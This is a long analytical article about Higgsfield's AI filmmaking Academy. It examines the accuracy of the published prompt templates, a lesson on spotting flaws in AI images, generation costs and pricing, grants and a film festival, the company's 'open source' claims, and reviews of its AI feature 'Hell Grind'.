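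The angles probably came from a table of lenses. On a full-frame camera, 84 and 18 degrees are the diagonal fields of view of a 24 mm and a 135 mm lens. The bank's template for an ordinary zoom also offers 29 degrees, which matches an 85 mm lens. Whoever wrote the dolly zoom seems to have chosen two sensible lenses and two sensible distances without checking them against each other. (Measuring the angle along the diagonal instead of the width doesn't change the 42%.)

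The numbers are placeholders that Higgsfield expects users to replace, but a beginner has no way of knowing that changing one requires changing another.

### Why the clip may look right anyway

If a real camera, or a virtual one in a 3D program such as Blender, followed the printed numbers, the person would shrink. A video model has no lens to set and no distance to measure. It converts the text into a numerical representation that steers the generation, drawing on patterns from the footage and descriptions in its training. The name of the move and the description of a stretching background probably affect the shot most. "84 degrees" may be little more than a hint that the picture should look wide.

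The model could therefore produce a convincing dolly zoom from instructions that no camera operator could follow. It could also shrink the person, or move the camera without zooming. A good result wouldn't show that the model had used the numbers. To test that, a learner would have to run the template several times with 84 degrees and several times with 42, keeping everything else the same. One clip of each wouldn't be enough, because every generation starts from different noise.

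The drone orbit template seems to have a similar problem. It describes the drone as travelling "screen-right" and also clockwise as seen from above. A drone that faces its subject and flies clockwise moves to its own left, so the two directions conflict if "screen-right" refers to the drone's flight. A video model that follows the prompt loosely might produce either direction.

The prompt bank gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often a model gets a move right, but the wording offers some clues. The template for a simple pan, in which the camera turns on the spot, rules out seven other kinds of movement. The one for a static shot rules out drift, shake, "breathing" and several more. A camera on a tripod doesn't drift, so the writers presumably added these phrases after watching models produce the unwanted movements.

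Zooming in and moving in are particularly easy to confuse because both make the subject bigger. But only moving the camera produces parallax, the shift of near objects against far ones. Higgsfield's zoom template rules out parallax, while its template for moving forward describes near objects sweeping past the edges of the frame. This wording is good for teaching even if the model doesn't follow it, because the learner then knows what to look for in the result.

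Higgsfield also offers ways to control the camera without a typed description. Cinema Studio 4.0 has more than 30 movement presets, and *Meet Cinema Studio 4.0* (2026) describes its new lenses as "direct controls". A preset saves typing and avoids contradictory wording, but it may still reach the model as text. With 3D Angles, a tool Higgsfield added to its ChatGPT plugin in October, users turn a photo into a 3D scene, choose a lens between 24 and 300 mm, and check the camera move in a draft before making the final video. The camera in such a scene has an actual position, so software could calculate a proper dolly zoom. The directors of "Hell Grind" had used Blender for a related reason, to fix where their characters stood.

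For most shots the imprecision probably doesn't matter much. A director who asks for a slow move towards a face will seldom care whether the camera stops at 2 metres or 2.3. The imprecision matters more when two clips have to match, or when an effect depends on exact geometry, as the dolly zoom does.

### Learning to spot slop

Adil Alimzhanov, Higgsfield's content lead and YouTube host, wants new users to learn early to see faults. He told TheWrap that AI images often look plastic, with skin that is too smooth, light that is too perfect and faces that are too symmetrical. In his training method, learners look at many pictures and clips and say what is wrong with each. He reasons that viewers may sense that something is off without being able to name it, and then lose interest in the story.

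The July course had a full lesson on this, Higgsfield's *Spot the slop*. Learners look for four kinds of fault in a still picture before they animate it:

- Shadows that drop straight to flat black instead of darkening gradually. The same black patches then appear on any character who enters the scene.
- Objects that look plausible at a glance but don't hold together, such as crates and railings. They turn to mush when the camera moves.
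- An effect in only part of the picture, such as rain in one corner.
- Oily or soapy surfaces, on which reflections crawl once the picture moves.

In the exercise, learners examine two pictures from Soul Cinema, Higgsfield's image model. Each picture has four hidden faults. Learners first predict what each fault would do to the video, then click where they think it is. A marker appears only if they click close enough. A separate practice app has more pictures and timed rounds.

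The lesson also covers the tendencies of two models. Google's Nano Banana Pro tends towards rigid symmetry and flat light, and it exaggerates edits, so a user who asks for graffiti on one wall may get it all over the building. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 sharpens everything, keeps the whole picture in focus and gives it a yellow tint. In one example it put the same texture on the cabinets and cars in a garage. Higgsfield is refreshingly blunt about the flaws of products it resells and of its own model, whose failures it used for the exercise.

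This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly. Higgsfield has since added GPT Image 2.5 and 2.6, and a learner who looks for a yellow tint may miss whatever the newer versions get wrong. The four general faults should last longer, but they will become rarer and harder to see.

There is some evidence that people can learn to do this. Matthew Groh of the Kellogg School of Management and colleagues found that people could tell real images from AI-generated ones about five times out of six, and did better when they looked for longer, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025). A newer study, reported in Scientific American, suggests that training can help people recognise AI-generated faces, although the best fakes now fool careful observers. Both studies concern telling real pictures from fake ones. The Academy's learners already know that the picture is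 AI-generated and only have to find what needs fixing, which is probably easier. Neither study shows whether Higgsfield's exercises improve anyone's films.

Higgsfield's *Test in Seedance* teaches learners to trace a fault to its cause by changing one thing at a time. If a hand is already misshapen in the reference picture, or stays misshapen when the learner changes the movement, the picture is probably the cause. If the picture is clean and the fault changes with the wording of the movement, the learner should rewrite that wording. If neither pattern appears, the learner has to simplify the test. Higgsfield warns that one successful rerun doesn't guarantee the next.

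The same logic applies to a whole shot. If a building loses its shape, the learner goes back to the location picture. If a character's face changes, the learner goes back to the character sheet. If both are sound but the character does the wrong thing, the learner revises the prompt. In Higgsfield's experience, people who skip the planning and go straight to generating can rewrite the same prompt ten times when the fault may lie elsewhere.

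A later course on judging AI film demonstrations extends this training from stills to finished clips. Its 11 lessons include ones on reading camera motion, faces under strain, and choreography, and the last is *Name the trade-off*. A learner who had taken the camera motion lesson would be better able to notice a dolly zoom in which the person shrinks.

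## The company's case that published prompts widen access to filmmaking

Mahi de Silva told TheWrap that Higgsfield published its prompts because of the gap between a great demo and what people can do with the platform themselves. He said AI companies had walked into studios, shown a demo and asked for an exclusive deal with a $100 million commitment, on trust. Those companies, he said, had "completely overpromised and underdelivered".

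In its festival guide of 10 August, Higgsfield describes "Hell Grind" and "Zephyr" as fully public, with "every prompt, asset, and generation behind every scene". If that includes the rejected clips, a producer could count the attempts behind a battle scene and estimate what a similar one would cost. A demo is usually a single good clip, so viewers can't tell how many attempts came before it. Film students rarely get to study a production's rejected takes, so access to them is probably the best argument for the open projects.

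The company also believes that knowledge of cameras, lenses, lighting and set design carries over to AI tools. That is plausible, because most of a detailed prompt consists of decisions that a film crew makes anyway. Someone who has lit a street at night knows to specify where the lamp is and which way the shadows fall. But this most helps people who already have the training. Newcomers who learn from the published prompts pick up the mistakes too. A camera operator would have a good chance of noticing that the Academy's dolly zoom doesn't balance, but a beginner would probably copy it.

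For beginners, Higgsfield builds part of the look into the software. Adil Alimzhanov gives the example of the prompt "girl standing in a park", which can return a shot with a deliberate camera angle, film grain and natural skin that the user didn't ask for. This makes the first day more encouraging, but the user doesn't learn how to choose an angle because Higgsfield has already chosen it.

De Silva insists that the company sells tools and doesn't compete with studios, which might otherwise be wary of it. The company's two feature films are slightly at odds with that claim, but Higgsfield does earn money when other people generate clips, so it gains by showing them how. A studio that had worked out how to keep a character's face the same for 95 minutes would have good reason to keep the method to itself.

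Natalia Vodianova Arnault, a supermodel who invested in the August funding round, made the access argument most directly. In Higgsfield's announcement, she described "a young person with an extraordinary eye and no budget" who can now tell a story. It is unclear how much of that person's budget problem a published prompt can solve.

### What a good prompt could save

The processing cost of an AI film depends on three numbers:

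cost per finished minute = final shots per minute × generations per final shot × price per generation

For the first episode of "Hell Grind", that comes to about 10 × 64 × $4.26, or roughly $2,800. These figures are rough because the price is based on the unsourced $69,000 total. The number of shots is mostly an artistic choice, and Higgsfield and its suppliers set the price. A better prompt can reduce only the number of generations, but that is also the number that could fall the most.

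| Generations per final shot | Cost per minute | Cost of a three-minute film |
|---|---|---|
| 64, as in the first episode | $2,800 | $8,300 |
| 32 | $1,400 | $4,100 |
| 10 | $430 | $1,300 |

If studying the open projects cut a beginner's attempts per shot from 64 to 10, the cost of a short film would fall from the price of a used car to that of a laptop. That would widen access to filmmaking without requiring Higgsfield to give anything else away. The company's published numbers don't measure whether the prompts have this effect.

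### Visitors, lessons and learners

According to Higgsfield's funding announcement, the Academy's 400,000 course visitors had completed 67,000 lessons by 17 August, or about one lesson for every six visitors. Neither figure measures how many people finished a course, since a visitor may have looked at one page and left, and a person who finishes ten lessons adds ten to the lesson count.

The 67,000 lesson completions would equal about 9,600 full courses if every learner had finished a seven-lesson course, or 6,700 if every learner had finished the ten-lesson "Blockbuster 4K". Even the larger figure is only 2.4% of the number of visitors. The current seven-lesson beginners' course opened only in October, so the August completions came from older courses of various lengths. The true number of finished courses is probably well below 9,600, since some learners always stop after a lesson or two.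 It could even be zero, if 67,000 people each finished one lesson.

Higgsfield's grants page now advertises "100,000+ creators learning" at the Academy, and the page for its beginners' course has a similar line. This is about a quarter of the August figure, which counted visitors. The new figure probably counts people who signed up or started a course, though neither page defines it, so the drop doesn't show that learners left. Higgsfield has more than 30 million users, so 100,000 is about one in 300, which fits Mashrabov's view that only a small minority will ever learn to prompt.

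In August the company announced Higgsfield For Good, a programme to supply AI tools to 70,000 students and 13,000 educators through YGA, a non-governmental organisation. Yerzat Dulat is also leading a science and technology programme in eight rural schools in Central Asia. These schemes could reach people who would never find the Academy, but the YGA partnership is for making visual science lessons, so it has little bearing on access to filmmaking.

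### Free credits

Higgsfield gives some creators credits through a grants scheme. Its staff review published projects every week and award up to 200,000 credits to the ones they choose. Creators don't have to apply, but they must publish the work as an Open Project, including the prompts. Higgsfield says it judges projects on idea, taste and craft, not on likes. A creator can win again with a new project.

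The "Hell Grind" production diary implies a price of roughly 4 cents a credit, which makes the largest grant worth about $8,000. At the first episode's rate, that would pay for just under three minutes of film, which is useful for a short but far too little for a feature. The criteria also favour people who have already managed without help, because Higgsfield wants to see "a project taken all the way to the end". A beginner therefore has to pay for a film before getting any support.

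The company's film festival had its own grants, which could help at an earlier stage. Entrants could publish one scene, a poster and a one-line summary to compete for credits to finish the film. The festival rules allowed up to 100,000 credits, or about $4,000, for a single project, so the total was presumably larger than the "100,000 Higgsfield credits pool" that Higgsfield's *Global Film Festival* advertises. Winners could spend the credits only on the winning project, and only until 14 September.

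### The million-dollar festival

The Higgsfield Global Film Festival offered $500,000 for first place, $200,000 for second and $100,000 for third. An audience award was worth another $100,000, and ten honourable mentions were worth $10,000 each. Entrants could work alone or in teams of up to four and submit as many films as they liked, each at least three minutes long. Entrants originally had 24 days, until 3 September, but Higgsfield extended the deadline to 16 September.

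The contest's jury included Pixar co-founder Edwin Catmull, "Ford v Ferrari" cinematographer Phedon Papamichael, and Paul W.S. Anderson, who directed films in the "Resident Evil" series. Higgsfield's festival site also lists the director of "The Crow" and "Dark City". Lang (2026), in *Pixar Co-Founder Ed Catmull Joins Jury For GenAI Film Competition*, an article for the animation site Cartoon Brew, pointed out that recruiting Catmull lets the company link its own product directly to Pixar's computer graphics. Lang doubted that outsiders would accept the comparison, or that the effects on artists would be as positive. Lang also wrote that entrants had to be Higgsfield subscribers. The rules that took effect five days later required only a registered account, although entrants still needed credits for whatever they generated.

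Some rules fit poorly with the idea that existing skills carry over. Editors and 3D artists could use ordinary software such as Blender and After Effects, but every sound had to come from an AI tool, so musicians could not record their instruments for the soundtrack and actors could not narrate the film. Higgsfield also banned the likeness of any real person, including the entrant and anyone who had consented. "The Cully Hill Boys", which used licensed likenesses, would have broken that rule.

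Films could reach the jury in two ways. Higgsfield's creative team chose films for the shortlist, and up to 50 more could join it through a public ranking based on votes, followers and comments. The company allowed entrants to ask their own followers for support, so the ranking favoured people who already had an audience, though the creative team could also choose films by unknown entrants.

The festival may have helped access most by publishing every eligible entry on the site after the deadline, along with its prompts, assets and generation history. A 15-person crew made "Hell Grind" with $400,000 of computing power, so a beginner can't copy much of the process. A three-minute film by someone with a few hundred dollars is a more realistic model. The site also includes the failures, among them thousands of projects that no jury liked.

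### What the 67,223 entries could be

Tóth (2026) reports in *67 ezer nevezésből jutott döntőbe egy magyar AI-film egy nemzetközi filmfesztiválon*, an article for the Hungarian news site Index, that "Roar", a Hungarian short by Donát Sisák, reached the final of a festival that received 67,223 entries from 176 countries. The similarity to the Academy's 67,000 lesson completions is a coincidence. Higgsfield published the lesson figure a month before the festival closed, and Tóth names the festival, its prize fund and Catmull's place on the jury.

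About one entry in 530 became one of the 126 finalists, and there were 14 prizes, or about one for every 4,800 entries. Divided among all the entries, the million dollars comes to about $15 each, enough for three or four generations at the "Hell Grind" price. Higgsfield got good value for the money because every complete entry had to appear in a public social media post with the company's watermark on the film.

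The typical entry was probably not made the way "Hell Grind" was. If all 67,223 entries were at least three minutes long, they would total more than 3,300 hours. Higgsfield allowed 22 days for screening and shortlisting. To watch every entry once in that time, about 19 people would have had to watch for eight hours a day, including weekends.

Higgsfield's revenue is an even tighter constraint. Sacra put the company's annual revenue run rate at $1 billion in September. At that rate, Higgsfield would have taken in about $100 million from all its customers during the 37-day contest, or $1,500 per entry. A three-minute film at the first episode's rate costs more than five times as much, and most of Higgsfield's revenue came from businesses unconnected to the festival. So entrants must have used far fewer or cheaper generations, or many entries weren't finished films. The count may include incomplete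 projects, which Higgsfield neither published nor judged.

Even so, the festival shows that many people are willing to try. Higgsfield's *Make Your Action Scene*, the page for a contest that had ended by mid-March, reports just over 8,750 participants. Even if only a quarter of the later entries were complete, that would be nearly 17,000 short films in under six weeks, though fewer people may have made them, since one person could enter many times.

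Higgsfield planned to announce the winners at the end of October, but the results seem to have attracted no press coverage.

### Do the prompts help people learn?

Teaching with finished prompts has a respectable theory behind it. Educational psychologists have found that in subjects such as algebra, beginners often learn more from studying solved problems than from struggling with unsolved ones, which is known as the worked-example effect. Beginners can follow each step of a solved problem without having to search for it.

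A prompt is a less reliable worked example than a solved equation, because the same prompt can produce a bad clip on the next run and learners can't tell which of its phrases mattered. They would learn more from seeing a failed prompt next to the successful one, with several clips from each. The open projects could supply such pairs if the generation histories are as complete as Higgsfield says, though someone would have to pick them out of thousands of generations.

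The festival created an unusually good opportunity to test this, because Higgsfield should be able to tell which entrants took Academy courses and how many generations they used for each final shot. Simply comparing entrants who took courses with those who didn't would be biased, because people who take courses are probably keener to begin with. The company could avoid this bias by comparing the same people before and after a course, or by giving a random half of new users early access to one. The Academy and grants pages currently give the number of learners but not how many finished a film or found paid work.

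By March 2026, Higgsfield had distributed $750,000 to users through contests and more than $1 million through a programme called Higgsfield Earn, according to *The Largest AI Film Competition Highlights Emerging Trends in Global AI Filmmaking*, a company release on XPR Media. It had also given away credits it valued at over $3 million. These payments came from the company that sells the tools, so they don't show that clients will hire the people who learn to use them. Since most of Higgsfield's revenue comes from advertising and marketing, a learner's first paid job is more likely to be a product video than a film.

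### Two filmmakers

The best success story is that of Nikolay Shestak, a Latvian filmmaker. In the action scene contest, a user called "shestak", almost certainly the same person, won second place and $100,000 for the film "Cupid". In October, Shestak won the top prize at the first Astana AI Film Festival in Kazakhstan. Euronews' *Latvian filmmaker wins €400,000 Grand Prix at Kazakhstan's AI film festival* (2026) reports that half of the festival's €1.8 million fund was for prizes and half for investment in AI teams and film production in Kazakhstan. The winning film, "The First Honest Day", was one of more than 8,000 entries from 125 countries, according to Oslobođenje's *Latvijski autor osvojio 450.000 dolara na prvom Astana AI Film Festivalu* (2026).

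Shestak's career supports the claim that AI tools can widen access to filmmaking, but it gives little support to the claim that published prompts do. Advanced Television's *AI film contest data points to industry living alongside Hollywood* (2026) discussed the finished contest on 16 March, five months before Higgsfield made the files of "Hell Grind" public, so Shestak must have learned to make "Cupid" some other way. In the same article, PJ Ace, who was on the company's contest jury and appears to be the newsletter writer pjace, credits Cinema Studio and Soul with having "really leveled the playing field", which is an argument for the software.

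Kévin Mendiboure's short film "Catacombs" gives a better idea of what working alone involves. Mendiboure had the idea ten years earlier, but it seemed impossible to make. Dean (2026), in *How a filmmaker turned a 10-year-old unmakeable movie idea into reality*, an interview for Creative Bloq, reports that the film took 3,229 generations and 242 hours. That is about six weeks of full-time work, with an average of one generation every four and a half minutes.

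It is unclear who paid for the generations. They would have cost nearly $14,000 at the "Hell Grind" price, although Mendiboure may have used cheaper models. Even $14,000 is very little for a film with a robot and a ruined Paris, and a filmmaker with savings or a sponsor could afford it. A beginner with neither would need almost two of Higgsfield's largest grants, plus six weeks without other work.

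## Whether the Academy is free and the films are open

One objection to the Academy is that it exists mainly to win customers. Higgsfield makes little effort to hide this, and TheWrap listed getting filmmakers onto Cinema Studio among the programme's aims. Plenty of software companies give lessons in their own products, but the objection has more force when Higgsfield calls the training free and the films "open sourced".

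### What a learner gets without paying

On the page for its beginners' course, "AI Creation: First Steps", Higgsfield promises "Nothing to buy." In the FAQ on the same page, it says visitors can watch all the lessons for free, but need a subscription and credits to do the required homework and unlock later lessons. If the homework is the only way to unlock the next lesson, these statements conflict, because someone who doesn't pay would get stuck near the start. Perhaps Higgsfield only means that it doesn't charge for the lessons themselves.

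The requirement dates from the course's release in mid-October, when Higgsfield stated it plainly in its list of product changes.

This was stricter than the July film course, which included free generations so that learners could reject a weak take and try again. In September, Creatify's *Is Higgsfield free?* (2026), a guide from a competing ad-video company, still listed 8 free generations for some Academy courses and more than 50 for others. Higgsfield had retired its old courses by then, so Creatify may have relied on an outdated page. TheWrap's August report that users could become "certified" for free may well have been right when it came out.

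Higgsfield states a subscription requirement only for the beginners' course. Its *Learn. Create. Ship. All in one place* has a "Start for free" button for the four film courses and mentions no fee for them. But each section of those courses ends with a practical step that requires generating something. Higgsfield says users without a subscription get a small set of models and no credits. Creatify found that the free plan allowed at most one generation and no commercial use.

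Anyone can watch the film courses for free, but following along costs money. Likewise, only people on paid plans could vote for the festival's audience award.

Higgsfield also uses the beginners' page to recruit promoters. Its partnership programme gives creators a full plan, renewed every month, and help with growing their audience. A separate affiliate scheme pays up to 25% commission for up to a year. New customers who sign up through an affiliate's link get up to 50% off, but the offer lasts only three hours. They could watch the whole beginners' course in that time, but would hardly have long enough to find out whether the software suits them.

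### What practice costs

Higgsfield's prices are hard to establish because the company varies its plans by the customer's country, as Higgsfield (2026) explained in June. This probably explains some contradictory reports. On 5 August, Segmind's *Higgsfield Credits Explained* listed Basic, Pro and Max plans at $9, $29 and $79, and concluded that the Starter, Plus and Ultra plans no longer existed. Creatify found Starter, Plus and Ultra on sale a month later. In *Higgsfield Pricing 2026*, Ramonov (2026) also reported them on sale, after rechecking the prices on 30 October.

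Segmind and Creatify both compete with Higgsfield, and Ramonov sells a tool for publishing finished videos. Creatify and Ramonov give the same prices, though:

| Plan | Billed monthly | Billed annually, per month | Credits per month | Seedance models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $19 | $19 | 270 | Only the lighter Fast and Mini versions |
| Plus | $59 | $47 | 1,200 | All |
| Ultra | $129 | $99 | 3,000 | All |

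The beginners' homework consists of two videos and one photo. By Higgsfield's conversion, Starter's 270 credits buy about 15 Seedance 2.0 Fast videos or 135 images, or about 18 credits per video and 2 per image. A learner who made five attempts at each task would use about 190 credits, so one month of Starter would be enough. The nominally free course would therefore cost $19, provided the learner finishes within the month and doesn't need many retries.

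Slow learners pay more, because unused plan credits expire at the end of each month. According to Creatify, Higgsfield refunds a first purchase only within seven days, keeps a fee of up to 6%, and gives no refund once the customer has spent any credits, so students who do the homework can't get one.

Ramonov points out that Higgsfield doesn't say how long the videos in its conversions are, but they are probably five-second clips at fairly low resolution. According to Higgsfield's *Seedance 2.0 Pricing in 2026* (2026), an eight-second clip at 720p costs 36 credits with the standard model and 28 with Fast, or 4.5 and 3.5 credits per second. At those rates, 18 credits buy about five seconds of Fast. Higgsfield used to advertise the Plus plan as about 53 standard videos for 1,200 credits, which also comes to five seconds each.

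A film exercise costs more than the beginners' homework. A learner who made a one-minute scene at the pace of "Hell Grind", with ten shots and ten attempts at each, would generate 100 clips. Each six-second clip would use 27 credits, so the scene would take 2,700 credits, or nearly all the credits in a $129 month on Ultra.

### One shot at the "Hell Grind" ratio

At the first episode's ratio of 64 generations per final shot, a single shot would cost this much with Seedance 2.0 at 720p, assuming that the June rates still apply and that the price rises in step with the length:

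| Length of each clip | Credits for 64 attempts | Cost at Ultra's monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1,440 | $62 |
| 8 seconds | 2,304 | $99 |
| 15 seconds | 4,320 | $186 |

Eight seconds is a sensible length because it leaves the editor a little to trim. At that length, the learner would pay about $99 for six seconds of film. A Plus subscriber would run out of credits after 33 attempts, about halfway through.

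The unsourced cost figure for the first episode implied about $270 per final shot. If that is right, the crew probably used longer clips or a higher resolution, which greatly affects the cost. Higgsfield's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* gives a price of $6.27 to $13.06 for an eight-second 1080p clip from the newer model, depending on the platform, so 64 clips would cost about $400 to $840.

Learners can practise more cheaply. With Seedance 2.5's Draft Mode, users generate rough 480p versions and pay for a sharp render of only the one they choose, though Higgsfield can't offer this in the US because ByteDance doesn't supply the model there. In September, the Plus plan also included seven days of unlimited use of Kling 3.0, another video model. A learner who set that week aside could make hundreds of attempts without spending a credit, and would probably learn a lot about choosing between takes.

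Very few beginners need 64 attempts at a shot. The ratio matters mostly because it shows how little the published prompts reduce a film's cost. Anyone can read the successful prompt for free, but adapting it to a different character or place means paying to generate again.

### What "open sourced" means here

On its page of official platforms, Higgsfield answers the question "Is Higgsfield open source?" with "No." The platform and its models are proprietary. The company says it is "open in a different way", because people can explore and recreate public projects on its website, and that this openness doesn't come as "a downloadable release". The explanation is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the funding announcement or with de Silva's talk of "this open sourcing" in TheWrap.

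The usual standard for open software is the Open Source Definition, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains. Users must be able to get the source code in the form a programmer would want to work on. The licence must let anyone change and share it, and must allow commercial use. Film has no equally accepted definition, but Blender Studio in Amsterdam has offered a good model for years. It makes films to test and promote Blender, the free 3D program, and publishes them with their production files.

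Its best-known film, "Big Buck Bunny", came out in 2008 under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. Anyone may copy the film, change it and sell the result, as long as they credit the makers. A student can open a scene in Blender, move the camera and render the shot again on a home computer.

| | "Hell Grind" | "Big Buck Bunny" |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the working material | Free on Higgsfield's site, without an account | Free |
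| Downloading the project | Higgsfield offers no downloadable release | Yes |
| Licence | Higgsfield names none when it describes its open projects | Creative Commons Attribution |
| Making a changed version | On Higgsfield, using credits | On any computer that runs Blender |
| Software behind the pictures | Closed models | Open source |

The difference between the two is what people may do with the files once they have them, not whether they pay for them. Open-source licences allow people to charge, and Blender Studio itself sells a subscription to training and production material.

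The missing licence is probably the biggest gap for a learner, because being able to see a picture doesn't give anyone permission to reuse it. Higgsfield invites people to recreate its projects, so a student can presumably put Jax into a new scene on the site. But Higgsfield's definition of an Open Project and its answer about open source don't make clear whether that student could sell the resulting film.

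Access to the models is a harder problem, and Higgsfield is only partly responsible for it. Higgsfield couldn't release Seedance, which belongs to ByteDance. It could release its own Soul models but hasn't. As a result, people can rebuild "Hell Grind" only while both companies keep the right model versions running. Between late August and early October, Higgsfield reported several periods when Seedance generations failed because of faults at the provider.

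Even with the same model, someone would also need a clip's seed to reproduce it. The seed is the number that fixes the random noise a generation starts from. Draft Mode keeps the seed between the rough version and the final render, so Higgsfield's software evidently stores at least some seeds. The company's definition of an Open Project mentions "settings" but doesn't specify whether they include the seed. A Blender file doesn't have this problem, because the same scene rendered with the same version and settings should look the same each time.

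Visitors can copy the text of a prompt and download skills and assets from the Academy. "Source-available", a programmers' term for code that people can read but not freely reuse, would describe the films better than "open source". Higgsfield generally uses the word "open" loosely. For example, its developer console, where customers pay for each generation from a prepaid balance, is called "Open Higgsfield".

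### Would the prompts work elsewhere?

De Silva says a copied prompt will probably lose visual coherence on another service, and that is likely true. But it could be true for three different reasons, and only some of them would justify calling the result "magic".

The simplest explanation is that the assets are missing, because the @ names don't load any pictures outside Higgsfield. But if the open project displays those pictures, a determined user could save them and upload them elsewhere. In June, Higgsfield listed Runway, Magnific and ByteDance's own Dreamina as selling Seedance 2.0 with up to nine references, the same limit as on Higgsfield. Cinema Studio's limit of 50 references came later, after "Hell Grind" premiered.

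Higgsfield's proprietary models, such as Soul, could also make a difference, unlike the standard Seedance 2.0 model, which all those companies sell. But on this film the Soul models mostly made still pictures, and a finished picture works on any service that accepts references. A user on another platform would miss the Soul models much more when designing a new character to match the old ones than when reusing Jax.

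The third possibility is hidden processing, meaning that Higgsfield's software changes or adds to a prompt before the video model receives it. The company does this in some of its products. OpenAI wrote that Higgsfield built such decisions into its planning software "rather than exposing users to raw prompts". OpenAI was describing advertisements and social videos, so its account doesn't show that the software rewrote the long prompts for "Hell Grind".

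Cinema Studio does something similar, but more visibly. Since version 3.5, users have been able to choose a genre, colour palette, lens and lighting style once, and the software applies them to every shot in the project. Someone who copies only the prompt doesn't get those choices. An Open Project may include these settings, in which case a user could add them to the prompt.

It would be fairly easy to find out which explanation matters most. A tester could take ten shots of Jax from different scenes and run each one five times on Higgsfield, with its original pictures and settings. The tester would then change one thing at a time, always using Seedance 2.0 at the same length and resolution:

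| Change from the full Higgsfield version | If the clips became less consistent |
|---|---|
| Remove the pictures | The assets matter |
| Keep the pictures but write the project settings into the prompt | The software handles settings better than typed words do |
| Use those same pictures and that same prompt on Runway | Higgsfield's processing matters |
| Replace the pictures with new ones from another company's image model | Higgsfield's image models matter |

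Viewers who didn't know which version they were watching would judge whether pairs of clips showed the same person in the same place. Runway may process prompts too, so repeating that part of the test on another service would be wise. At the June prices of $1.55 per eight-second clip on Higgsfield and $2.88 on Runway, the 250 clips would cost about $450. TheWrap mentions no such test to support de Silva's statement.

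The pictures would probably account for most of the loss. That would be good for learners, because they could take the method, and perhaps the assets, to whichever service was cheapest. If hidden processing had a large effect, that would be worse for both learners and the Academy, because the prompts it teaches from would be an incomplete record of what the model received.

### Other places to learn

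Free lessons tied to a paid product are normal in this business. Runway, which makes its own video models, also publishes free tutorials and charges for most of the practice. Its cheapest plan costs $15 a month and, by Higgsfield's count, buys only about two standard Seedance 2.0 clips, though it may buy more clips made with Runway's own models. By comparison, Higgsfield's $19 looks reasonable.

Live teaching costs far more. AInVFX's *Generative AI Bootcamp for Film and TV* advertises 60 hours of live classes for $2,995, or about $50 an hour, including cloud computing. Two instructors help each student build a workflow for their own project in ComfyUI, an open-source program for connecting AI models. The bootcamp had trained only 13 professionals in its first two rounds, so it serves a different market. But its students get criticism of their work from a person, unlike the Academy's beginners.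 The Academy's ungraded homework is a bigger weakness than its subscription.

Someone with no money would do better to start with Blender. They can use it to learn about cameras, lenses and lighting, and can repeat every exercise for free if they have a suitable computer. But producing anything that looks like a film takes much longer.

### The marketing record

Distrust of the Academy's advertising also comes from how Higgsfield has promoted itself before. In February 2026, Forbes reported on the promotional kit with the apparent stock clips, which de Silva said had gone out by mistake. X suspended the company's account the same month, and sponsored videos drew a backlash in August.

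Higgsfield pays some of the people who recommend it. That is a reason to be careful with praise for the company online, though none of this shows that the lessons are bad.

The company's price promotions also deserve care. On 5 August, Segmind found a "58% OFF" label on the annual billing switch, while the plans offered 38% off, 48% off or nothing. A month later, Creatify found a "30% OFF" badge above plans with annual discounts of 20%, 23% and nothing, although the badge belonged to a separate offer. Both companies have an interest in making Higgsfield look bad, but anyone could have checked these figures against the price list at the time.

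A July dispute over the terms of use is more relevant to people who publish open projects. On 23 July, Higgsfield sent out new terms that gave it a permanent, irrevocable licence over users' content and listed promotion among the permitted uses. A critical analysis posted on X passed 300,000 views within days. The company replied that creators own their work and that it never uses private work in its marketing. By 26 July it had published revised terms that removed the permanent licence and limited promotional use to work that people share publicly or agree to have promoted.

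Three days is a quick response, and Segmind considered the rewrite a real improvement after comparing the two versions clause by clause. But to get a grant, creators still have to publish an Open Project, which lets Higgsfield use their work in its advertising.

Two other clauses got less attention. Under both versions, Higgsfield may train its models on content from users without an enterprise contract, and deleting the content only stops future use. The first version promised at least 15 days' notice of important changes, but the rewrite promises only "reasonable advance notice".

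## Whether the methods make good films

"Hell Grind" is a fairly generous test of whether Higgsfield's method is worth learning. The crew were professionals with $400,000 of computing power, and in the first episode they threw away 63 clips for every one they kept. Few of the Academy's learners could afford to work this way. If the film still has a fault despite these advantages, a beginner who follows the same method will probably run into it too.

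### Who saw the film

Most of the full reviews come from people Higgsfield invited. JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026) is by a critic who was invited to the market screening, and the site had published the film's trailer as an exclusive that same week. Barlow (2026), in the TechRadar review *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*, discloses attending the London premiere as the company's guest. Westfield's account of the New York screening is a repost that doesn't name the writer or the original publisher. Mashrabov addressed the audience there and spoke to the writer, so the screening was probably a company event too.

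The guests weren't especially kind. JoBlo's critic found the film tedious and thought it worse than even the weakest films made by people.

Some of the harshest verdicts are about the trailer, including Bleasdale's in The New World and, apparently, The A.V. Club's. Ruimy (2026), in *‘Hell Grind’*, a post on the film site World of Reel, also pointed readers to the first 20 minutes on YouTube. Ruimy's complaints about jittery frame rates, awkward action and a video-game look are so similar to JoBlo's that I wouldn't count them as separate evidence.

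All of these reviewers also knew how Higgsfield had made the film. JoBlo's critic wrote that it "screamed 'AI' from beginning to end", but admitted that it might have passed at first glance without the warning. Knowing probably made the reviewers quicker to notice faults. A fairer comparison would be to show the same scene to two groups and tell only one that AI had made it.

### What the reviewers agree on

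| | JoBlo, Cannes | Barlow, London | Westfield, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters' appearance | Fairly consistent | Consistent for 90 minutes | Not discussed |
| Action | Little choreography or weight | Often the strongest part | Visually impressive, partly like a video game |
| Faces | The eyes gave them away | Never convincingly real | Eerie laughter, unsettling children |
| Voices | One accent changed and changed back | Not discussed | One accent seemed to change |
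| Dialogue | Always awkward, with clichéd slang | Like a chatbot writing a film | Not discussed |
| Story | A riff on the 1986 film "Solarbabies" | Mostly held together | Passable |

JoBlo's critic and Barlow disagree about the action, but both credit the film with keeping its characters recognisable. This was the crew's hardest technical problem, and their reference sheets were meant to solve it. Mashrabov told Barlow that the team had modelled the main character on a Higgsfield employee. That may have made the character easier to keep consistent, because the team could have photographed the employee's face from as many angles as they liked.

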